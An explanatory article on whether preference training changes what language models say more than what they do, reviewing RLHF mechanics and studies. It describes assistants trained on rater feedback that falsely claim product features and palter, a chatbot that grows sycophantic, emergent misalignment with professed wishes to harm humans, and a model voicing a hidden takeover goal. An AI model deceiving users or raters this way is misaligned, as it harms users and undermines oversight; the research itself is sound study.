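# Does preference training change what language models say more than what they do?

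## How preference training works and what the dispute is about

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce the responses that raters prefer. A rater, either a person or another AI model, compares two or more responses to the same request and marks the best one. Training then makes similar responses more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, released in 2022. Most developers of leading assistants have used some version of it since.

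The raters mostly read text, but language models increasingly work as agents. An agent pursues a task by making tool calls, which are structured outputs that a program executes, such as an instruction to send an email or query a database. Some argue that preference training teaches a model to express good values without making it act on them, because the feedback rewards what raters can read. If so, what a model says in conversation is a poor guide to how it will handle an inbox or a bank account.

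### From base model to assistant

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, gives only Bush's name and his dates in office.

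The classic method for turning a language model into an assistant comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who used it to make InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The model learns to imitate them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This shows it what an answer looks like, but not which of two passable answers is better.

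That information comes from comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. Any two contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time. The researchers then used the pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response.

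That number has no meaning by itself. It gets one from the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If response A has the score a and response B has the score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

An exercise in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses scores of 3.0 and 1.2. There b − a is −1.8, e^(−1.8) is about 0.165, and the formula gives 1/1.165, or roughly 86 percent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 13.0 and 11.2 would give the same answer, and equal scores always give 50 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. In Bista's example, it is about 0.15 if the rater chose the higher-scoring response and about 1.95 if the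 rater chose the other, so the pairs the reward model gets wrong change it most.

From here on the reward model stands in for the raters. The fine-tuned model writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For each response, the algorithm tries to maximize

score − β × log(probability of the response now / its probability at the start)

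The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, and developers set its strength with the number β. If a response has become twice as likely as it was at the start, its penalty is 0.69 × β, since the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what raters compared. Without it, an algorithm that maximizes the score will eventually find strange responses that score well but that no rater would choose.

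*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times that same log ratio and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

After this training, raters preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Each training episode ends after the model gives one response to one prompt and receives a reward. In a game or a robotics task, by contrast, an action changes what the learner faces next. Lambert lists this as one of the main differences between RLHF and ordinary reinforcement learning.

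### From robots to text, and partly back

The same mathematics applies when people judge actions instead of text. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the method to train simulated robots and Atari players in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched two clips of the learner's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers used the formula above, with predicted rewards summed over each clip, and likened the result to the Elo ratings of chess players. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips and land upright.

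Starting in 2019, work on language models moved the comparisons to text, and later work covered summaries, instructions and dialogue. Among the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, about 46 percent asked for a piece of writing, 12 percent were open questions and 11 percent asked for ideas. So if preference training does change what models say more than what they do, the reason is probably what raters compare and how far a model generalizes from it, rather than the learning rule.

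Lambert's account alone supports different expectations on that last point. He describes the preference stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, but he also reports that RLHF generalizes across domains far better than supervised fine-tuning.

Current training includes actions again. Preference training is now one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and developers have recently put much of their effort into coding agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes preference training with AI raters that also included multi-turn tool-use tasks, in which the model helped a simulated customer who did not volunteer all the necessary information. The model learned to ask follow-up questions, but it also began asking unnecessary ones in other conversations, and the developers had to add graders to penalize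 the habit. When a change trained in one setting appears in another, it is called carry-over. In this case the carry-over was from tool use to chat, whereas the dispute is mostly about carry-over from chat to tool use.

### A scale from word to act

"Saying" and "doing" are less distinct for a language model than for a person, since everything it produces is text. What varies is what happens to the text afterwards. A single value, fair sharing, can show up at six points on a scale:

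| Point on the scale | What it looks like for fair sharing |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire answer | The model rates the statement "shared money should be split evenly" from 0 to 100 |
| Advice to a user | A user asks how to split a bonus with a colleague, and the model recommends a share |
| Choice in a described scenario | The model reads about two teams with one budget and picks an option from a list |
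| Choice with payoffs | The model plays a game in which each split gives points to it and to a partner |
| Tool call | The model sends two amounts to a payment program, which pays them out |
| Long trajectory | The model runs a project over dozens of steps, and the split is one decision among many |

Further down the table, the output starts to have consequences and the relevant value becomes less obvious. A questionnaire names fairness explicitly, but in a long trajectory (the full sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results) there may be no mention of it.

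Researchers put "action" at different points on this scale. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an action is a single move in a grid world described in text. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), it is a choice in a strategic game. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the chosen one, which goes beyond ranking tasks but falls short of agentic work. *Value Leakage* (2026) covers both ends of the scale. It asks models to rate activities from 0 to 100 and measures how long they persist in an agentic task that leads to a donation. Their persistence depended on who would receive the money.

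What a researcher counts as action can decide the result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compares models' rankings of outcomes with the effort they put into a task. It cites earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. A researcher who counts advice as action would conclude from that work that models act on their preferences, while one who counts only task performance would find little sign that they do.

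The most useful distinction is between text that only informs a reader and text that has an effect. Stated values are what a model says it values or would do, in a questionnaire or in conversation, including any advice it gives. Conduct is what the model does when its output has an effect, through payoffs, a tool call or a series of steps. Choices in described scenarios resemble conduct, but they belong with stated values because nothing happens as a result.

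### What would test the claim

In those terms, the claim is that the same preference training changes a model's stated values more than its conduct. Experiments can test this. A gap between what a finished model says and what it does is much easier to measure, but it is weak evidence for the claim because it doesn't show how much training changed either one.

Suppose a hypothetical model works for one of two teams that share a budget. When someone asks it in conversation what share the other team should get, it says 50 percent and talks warmly about fairness. But when it is given a tool that pays out the budget, it sends the other team 33 percent. At least three different training histories could have produced this 17-point gap.

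| What training did | Share the model states, before and after | Share it pays out, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words more than conduct | 35% → 50% | 30% → 33% |
| Changed both equally | 35% → 50% | 18% → 33% |
| Changed almost nothing | 49% → 50% | 32% → 33% |

All three rows end with a stated share of 50 and a payment of 33, so a test of only the finished model can't distinguish them. Only the top row fits the claim. There, training changed the stated share by 15 points and the payment by 3, so one fifth of the change carried over. In the middle row, all of the change carried over, and the payment through the tool is low because it started low. In the bottom row, the gap existed before preference training began, so earlier stages must have caused it.

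The subtraction works because both columns measure a percentage of a budget. Most pairs of measurements don't share a unit. For example, a one-point rise on a seven-point agreement scale can't be compared in size with a ten-dollar rise in a payment. Questionnaire scores can also have a maximum, so a model that already gives fairness 95 out of 100 can gain only five more points, however much its conduct improves. The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends partly on how researchers elicit the answers, which is the subject of *Mind the Gap* (2026).

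One remedy is to estimate the same quantities from both kinds of data. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* estimates the weights that models place on a partner's payoff, on inequality and on the environment. The weights on the partner and the environment were higher when estimated from one-shot questions than from play in strategic games, while the weight on inequality was close to zero in both. This is a real gap on a common scale, but it was measured at a single point in time, so it can't show which of the three histories produced it.

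Lack of skill can also be mistaken for lack of values. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that information relevant to a task can remain available inside a model even when the model acts poorly. An agent that misuses the payment tool might underpay the other team for reasons unrelated to fairness, which is a good reason to keep the tool task easy. It is also a reason to take the "before" measurement on the model that has had supervised fine-tuning, because a raw base model may not be able to make a tool call at all.

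Finally, the comparison needs a control, because models go through many kinds of training and any of them may affect conduct. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) started with models that had received character training, which included a fondness for cheese and a pro-America leaning. It tracked these preferences and the models' harmful actions in an agentic test during further reinforcement learning. Some runs used a reward that worked against the trained character, and harmful actions rose. In control runs from the same starting point, which used harmless prompts and rewarded helpfulness, harmful actions ended 6 to 11 percentage points lower. This suggests that the opposing reward caused the increase. After ordinary training on code, the pro-America preference stood at 59.5 percent in one version of the model and 77.0 percent in another, which the study counts as erosion. Harmful actions were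 no more common than before, so words and conduct can evidently change separately. But a pro-America leaning and a harmful action are different things, so these figures cannot be used to calculate a carry-over as two shares of one budget could.

Two rival views make predictions that differ from the top row of the table. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model can simulate many characters and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that character produces the tool calls as well as the conversation, words and conduct should change together. The other view is that the effect of training depends mainly on whether it covered a given situation, so conduct should lag behind words only where developers left tool use out of the training.

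## The view that feedback rewards what raters can read

The argument that preference training changes words more than conduct starts from the fact that a rater usually compares two responses before anyone has acted on either. Lambert and Calandra note in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) that RLHF lacks the environment of ordinary reinforcement learning. The consequences of a response can therefore affect its reward only through the rater's guess about them.

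The hypothetical model that shares a budget between two teams might report "I've divided the money fairly" whether it paid the other team half the budget or a third. A rater who reads only the report would have no basis for preferring either split. In an ordinary chat the model pays no one, so the rater can judge only how it talks about fairness.

### From appearance to reward

Suppose that a rater's score for a response depends on how well it reads and on how well the rater expects things to turn out for the user:

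score = appearance + w × predicted outcome

The number w is the weight the rater puts on the outcome. Predictions can be wrong, so the predicted outcome equals the actual outcome plus the rater's error, which gives

score = appearance + w × actual outcome + w × error

If raters accurately predict the consequences of two responses that read equally well, they score the one with better consequences higher, and training works as intended.

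Raters often can't tell which of two responses will lead to the better outcome. If the responses also read alike, raters are equally likely to choose either one, so training doesn't favor a harmless response over a harmful one. Any small difference in appearance, such as a friendlier tone, will determine which one they choose.

The problem is worse when the response can influence the rater's prediction. Raising the prediction by one point without changing the outcome adds as much to the score as improving the outcome by one point, and it is usually easier. For example, a shopping assistant can claim that a television has a feature it lacks. If the user acts on that claim, the sentence that raised the predicted outcome can lower the actual one.

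For example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. An honest assistant says so, the shopper leaves with nothing, and the outcome is 0, as the rater expected. A dishonest assistant says that one has 8K. The rater expects an outcome of 1, but the shopper buys the wrong television and the outcome is −1. If w is 1 and both responses are equally well written, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the false response a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison (1/(1 + e^(−1))). If the rater learned the outcome before choosing, the rater would compare −1 with 0, and the false response would win only 27 percent of the time.

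This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far training moves toward the false response, but doesn't reverse the direction.

### An experiment with a shopping assistant

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism and a remedy for it in *RLHS*, whose final version appeared in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. They value a conversation in two ways. Its foresight value is the utility the user expects when it ends. The assistant's words helped form the user's beliefs, so the assistant can raise this value by making the user too optimistic. Its hindsight value is the expected utility estimated by a separate "world model", a language model that predicts what happens next. If the researchers leave the conversation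 out of the world model's prompt, the assistant can't bias the estimate with its words and can raise it only by leading the user to a better decision.

Ordinary preference training uses the foresight value. In RLHS, which stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the user makes a decision, the world model simulates the result, and the rater sees that result before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a rater can still miss after seeing N steps of what follows. If rewards at each step vary by at most R and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, then later events can change the comparison by at most

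γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 if the rater sees none of the steps that follow, about 3.1 if the rater sees ten, and about 0.05 if the rater sees fifty.

In the main experiment, the assistant helped a customer choose among three products. Each had a price and eight features, such as resolution and screen size for a television. The assistant could see whether each feature was listed as present, absent or unspecified, but the customer couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. The customer had one firm requirement and could buy any of the products or nothing. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the world model. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and tested the results on 1,200 new scenarios.

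They scored each purchase by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A product that meets the requirement scores the lowest price among qualifying products divided by the price paid. In one scenario the customer needed 8K resolution, which two televisions had, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 0.77. A third television cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. An assistant trained on immediate feedback said it had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

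The customer also rated the service from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the rating to run from −1 to 1. In the Llama-2-7B results below, PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training against a reward model, and DPO is the method that needs no reward model.

| Method | What the rater saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
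| PPO | A simulated outcome as well | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | An outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | A simulated outcome as well | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. A satisfaction of 0.97 corresponds to a rating of about 4.9 out of 5. No result scores below −1 on utility, and only a purchase that fails the customer's one requirement scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of these customers made such a purchase. They were satisfied because they didn't know this yet. The rating instructions reserved the lowest mark for misleading or incorrect information, so the simulated customers were supposed to care about accuracy, but they had no way to check it.

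Simulated outcomes made true utility positive, even when the small assistant's own model supplied them. That model's predictions were less accurate, but the assistant could not influence them by what it said to the customer. Satisfaction was lower, partly because an honest assistant sometimes has to tell customers that nothing on sale suits them.

One failure supports the argument better than the successes do. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81 instead of 1. In this version of the method, raters learned about the product the customer bought but not about the alternatives, so they could catch a false claim about the purchase but not a better deal that the assistant had left out. When the gap in what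 raters could see moved to the alternatives, the misleading behavior moved there too.

### What real shoppers thought

The same study also recruited 200 people online. Each went through a single shopping scenario, with prewritten answers from a version of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO on either immediate feedback or hindsight. Participants rated the service, then buyers learned whether their product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product. The regret rate measures how often buyers wanted to return it.

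| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The top row is most relevant to the argument. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost identically, although one was far more likely to leave them with the wrong product. People's first ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

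The difference of 0.05 points also suggests a limit on how much ratings reward false claims. Simulated customers had rated the misleading assistant much higher than the honest one, so training on their ratings strongly encouraged false claims, but these real shoppers gave the misleading assistant almost no advantage. The two results aren't strictly comparable because they come from different models and training methods. Still, the shoppers' ratings are closer to the case in which two responses read alike than to the one in which false claims win. If real raters behave like these shoppers, their ratings would do little to discourage false claims, but might not encourage them much either.

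### Claims and internal estimates

A model that makes false claims after training may no longer represent the facts correctly, or it may still represent them and make the claims anyway. The same group examined this question in a second study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In each of the shopping scenarios, the researchers picked the cheapest product and varied whether the assistant's information listed the feature the customer wanted as present, absent or unspecified.

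After preference training, Llama-3-8B claimed more often that the product had the feature. The rate rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when its information showed the feature was absent, and from 20.9 to 84.5 percent when its information didn't cover the feature. For Llama-2-7B, the same rates rose from 18.8 to 70.9 percent and from 22.3 to 79.1 percent.

To estimate what the model internally treated as true, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

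index = 1 − |correlation between the internal estimate and the claim|

An index of 0 means that claims follow the estimates perfectly, and 1 means that the two are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of its estimate would also score 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its estimates. Preference training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, but mostly not confused about them.

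This resembles the pattern that the argument predicts. Raters judged the claims, which changed a great deal, but not the multiple-choice estimates, which seem to have changed less. But multiple-choice answers are also text the model produces when asked, so the difference between them and the claims is weak evidence of what the model would do with a payment tool.

The study also found harm that didn't depend on outright falsehood. "Paltering" means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In a regression on the shoppers' results, paltering lowered utility by 0.49 before preference training and by 0.89 after it. Raters who check facts could still miss this harm, because every sentence of a misleading answer can be true.

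Paltering became 57.8 percent more frequent on the shopping task, but the increase was only 7.9 percent on a separate set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, and 4.1 percent on political questions. The training had some effect on how the model talked in general, but most of the change occurred in situations similar to the one in which raters had rewarded it.

### Raters who watch actions still have to guess

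Raters might misjudge an agent even if they could watch what it does instead of reading what it writes. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give one reason in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. A clip of behavior ends at some point, and a rater who cares about the result has to guess what the agent will do next. That guess depends on how capable the rater thinks the agent is.

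Their example is a self-driving car choosing between a fast road along a cliff and a longer, safe road. A rater who believes the car drives perfectly should prefer the cliff road. If the car is in fact unreliable, training on that preference teaches it to drive where small mistakes are fatal. Their formula replaces the usual scores with a measure of how good each action is if the agent afterwards behaves as the rater expects. They prove, for a simple setting, that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss is at most ten times δ.

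Simulations on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares mostly fit this account. The researchers varied how often agents moved at random and generated preferences from simulated raters with different beliefs about how often that happened. An agent that never moved at random scored an average of 7.92 when the rater knew this and 3.47 when the rater thought half its moves were random. An agent that moved at random half the time averaged −7.36 when the rater knew this and −8.45 when the rater thought it never did. The exception was an agent with 10 percent random moves, which did better when the rater assumed none (3.11) than when the rater was right (1.47).

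The researchers then tested whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. They then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious drive, both legal. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also included only answers that participants said they were extremely confident in.

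Showing raters the actions themselves removes one source of error, but when an agent sends emails or moves files, much of what matters still happens after the last step a rater sees. Methods that give feedback on whole trajectories may have the same problem.

### Do the results apply to real raters and larger models?

Simulated raters produced the training data for the shopping assistants. Liang and colleagues checked the simulation against 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The model's preferred store matched the majority's choice every time, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. These results are reassuring about shopping, but ten scenarios are few. The simulated raters also acted as customers and judged which service was more satisfactory, whereas developers often employ contractors who follow detailed guidelines. A contractor with access to the product information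 would have caught most of the false claims.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta partly on heart reactions, which users of the company's chatbot can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers combined a reward model that predicts hearts with others for helpfulness and safety. The version with the largest weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them from live users. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, and with too much weight on hearts the model began adding sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The heart reward model also tended to penalize appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart to an assistant that turns them down.

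This is good evidence that optimizing for immediate reactions changes how responses read, and it comes from real people and a model about ten times the size of the shopping assistants. It is weaker evidence about consequences, because the researchers did not track what users did with the answers. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later, although they may not have benefited from it.

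Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring harm. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users sent messages the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes preferred the more problematic response. But the researchers note that high ratings could reflect a real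 wish to defer to the assistant, in which case the raters were not mistaken about what they wanted.

Few studies have asked people to rate the same chatbot conversation twice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had eight people rate conversations immediately and again about two days later, when an email on a related topic suggested that they might have acted on the advice. Among 71 pairs of ratings, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's description, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The fall in trust fits the argument, but the evidence is thin. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045), and the change would not be significant after correcting for five tests. More than two thirds of the captured conversations were also about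 homework.

*Position* (2026), which calls for language models to be optimized for users' well-being, argues that single-session comparisons favor agreement and validation over outcomes that take longer to appear. The studies of real users support the claim about immediate reactions fairly well. None of them shows an effect as large as the drop in utility in the simulated shop, where customers had a single requirement, couldn't check whether it was met and had no other source of information.

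### Why this doesn't settle the question about conduct

In all the shopping experiments, the harm came through what the assistant told the customer. The customer did the buying, so nothing the assistant produced counts as conduct. The experiments show that raters reward appearance over consequences they can't see. The claim that preference training changes what models say more than what they do also requires that conduct stay roughly the same while the words improve.

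If two ways of acting earn equal rewards, training doesn't directly favor either, but it can still change how often each occurs. The same parameters produce a model's advice and its tool calls, so an update that makes the advice more pleasing may also change the tool calls, for better or worse. Training on shopping conversations alone had similar side effects on other text tasks. After training on immediate feedback, Llama-3-8B's accuracy at recognizing made-up answers to questions fell from 57 to 50 percent. The model originally refused 62 percent of requests for private email addresses. It refused 58 percent after training on immediate feedback and 71 percent after training with hindsight, though no rater had compared responses about email addresses.

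The direction of the change also fits poorly with the usual claim that models learn to voice good values they don't act on. In the shop, training made the assistant friendlier but less truthful, so what it said got worse. This kind of feedback improves stated values only where raters recognize and reward good ones. Raters can do that with a statement about fairness, but they can't tell that a statement about a television is false.

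A direct test would let the shopping assistants buy the product. A model that has learned to oversell the $1,010 television might still order the right one when a customer gives it the requirement and a budget, because its internal estimate of the features is largely intact. It might instead order the television it would have recommended in its sales pitch.

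## The view that training shapes a character that also acts

Suppose the shop gave the misleading assistant the customer's budget and let it place the order. People who hold the persona view would expect its training in sales talk to make its orders worse too. Raters rewarded it for claiming features that televisions lacked, and a salesperson who does that is also more likely to cheat customers in other ways. By the same reasoning, training an assistant to talk honestly should make it order honestly.

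A model's sentences and tool calls are both text produced by the same parameters. Training can still change its words and conduct separately, because a model can learn to respond differently to different inputs. The persona account gives a reason to expect that they will usually change together.

### From many characters to one Assistant

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic start from what a model must learn to predict text. They gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he is secretly pursuing himself. The model wrote that David gave her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story this way, it had to represent what David wants and what Linda knows. Base models learn to represent many people, fictional characters and AI systems in this way, and Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters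 personas.

After pre-training, the model has a distribution over personas, including many guesses about what the "Assistant" in a dialogue is like. Each example in later training is evidence about those guesses. If developers train the model to give a certain response to a request, guesses under which the Assistant would respond that way gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, which the instructions and earlier messages in a conversation narrow further. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant character would do.

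No character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's format for tool calls, so the model has to learn it later. On this account, the model learns that the Assistant knows the format, while the Assistant's traits still shape what it does with the tools.

The budget example shows how far such updating can change conduct. Suppose a model starts with three guesses about the Assistant's character, each with a weight. A fair Assistant recommends an even split and divides the money that way. A two-faced Assistant recommends an even split but keeps more for its own team. An openly selfish Assistant keeps more and usually says so. The fair and two-faced characters each recommend an even split 90 percent of the time, and the selfish one does so 10 percent of the time. Each training response that recommends an even split multiplies the three weights by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the model then rescales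 them to total 100 percent. After several such responses, the selfish character has almost no weight left.

| | Two-faced characters are rare | Two-faced characters are common |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (fair, two-faced, selfish) | 50%, 20%, 30% | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| Recommends an even split, before and after | 66% → 90% | 66% → 90% |
| Pays an even split, before and after | 50% → 71% | 35% → 50% |
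| Share of the change that carries over | 89% | 63% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the persona view depends on what share of the characters who talk about fairness also practice it. Training on conversation removes characters who say the wrong thing, but it can't distinguish a fair character from a two-faced one, so the ratio between those two doesn't change. If most characters who talk about fairness also practice it, much of the training carries over from words to actions. If nearly all of them were two-faced, the persona view would predict the same gap between words and actions as the argument about raters.

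AIs that hide their goals behind a friendly manner are common in fiction, and language models are trained on such stories. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips", a standard goal for dangerous AIs in AI takeover stories, and then gave the user an ordinary, friendly answer. This shows that the model can readily simulate a deceptive character, but not how much weight such a character normally has, because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret. Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories of admirable AIs to the training data, partly because they expect the Assistant to draw on the AI characters the model has already learned about.

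They also accept that some behavior may not come from any persona. For example, training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas to keep users engaged, even though none of the personas has that goal. They expect models mostly to reuse personas, because adapting an existing ability is easier than learning a new one, but they think much larger amounts of later training could weaken this tendency.

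### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for the account is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads it to behave badly in unrelated settings. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to answer simple programming requests with insecure code also expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, though the coding tasks mentioned neither.

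Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about character. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than average to be malicious, so the training examples make a malicious Assistant more probable. A variation on the experiment supports this explanation: when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, because writing it is then just following instructions. An explanation based only on the code would not predict this difference. The same kind of inference can also have harmless effects. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

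*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned three models on medical, financial and sports data, then asked each one 168 questions from outside its training domain, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time, the financial model 34.5 percent and the sports model 27.3 percent. The paper also tested fixed pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, all written by the medical model. In nine of ten held-out pairs, fine-tuning had made the misaligned answer more probable relative to the aligned one in all three models. One would expect this if all three had moved toward a similar character, since the financial and sports models were trained on different data from the model that wrote the answers.

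Evidence from inside a model also supports this view. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in misaligned versions of the model. Misaligned behavior became more common when the pattern was artificially strengthened and less common when it was weakened. The pattern also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so the model probably learned it during pre-training. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns inherited from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make this kind of evidence look stronger than it is.

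Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiments, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment than weaker ones. If so, the effect is unlikely to disappear as models improve.

Neither experiment shows that training on words changes what an agent does. Training models to write insecure code changed what they said, specifically the views they professed. Writing such code is closer to conduct than giving an opinion is, although no one ran the code in these experiments. Training on the medical data changed the models' text answers to other questions.

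### Choices that change self-descriptions

A second group of experiments also tests whether training a model's choices changes how it describes itself. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on choices alone and found that the models could then describe the tendency they had learned. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated this with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to make risky choices, such as taking a 50 percent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. None of the training examples asked the model to describe itself. The researchers then asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, and how it would rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. All of its answers described it as risk-seeking.

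After being trained to write insecure code, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B described its code as insecure in 85 percent of answers. Another model learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a particular word without realizing that this was the aim. When asked afterwards what the word was, it gave answers that pointed to the right one 66 percent of the time for "ring" and 56 percent for "spring".

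The researchers got these results by adding a very small set of trainable numbers to a single layer of each model. This addition can push the layer's output in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. An addition with far more capacity, spread across all layers, gave similar results, with 100 percent for risk and 82 percent for insecure code. This suggests that the self-descriptions did not change merely because the small addition lacked the capacity to change the choices separately.

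A model trained to pick the risky option might also answer "risk" out of habit, without any self-knowledge. That possibility matters for claims about self-awareness, but it matters less here because training on choices changed a stated value either way. *Looking Inward* (2024) adds evidence that such reports can follow behavior. Researchers trained models to predict their own behavior, and the predictions changed when the behavior was changed.

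Bozoukov and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the internal changes behind the two self-descriptions in versions of Qwen trained on each task. This fits the persona view less well, because a reckless character might both gamble and write careless code, and the changes should then overlap. Adding the risk-related change to the code setting led to descriptions of insecure code in only 18 to 22 percent of answers, and adding the code-related change to the risk setting led to risk-seeking descriptions in 10 to 11 percent. They suggest that models may adopt separate personas for separate contexts. Gambling and writing insecure code are also different traits in people, so the lack of overlap is only moderate evidence against a single character.

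### Training a character and then rewarding the opposite

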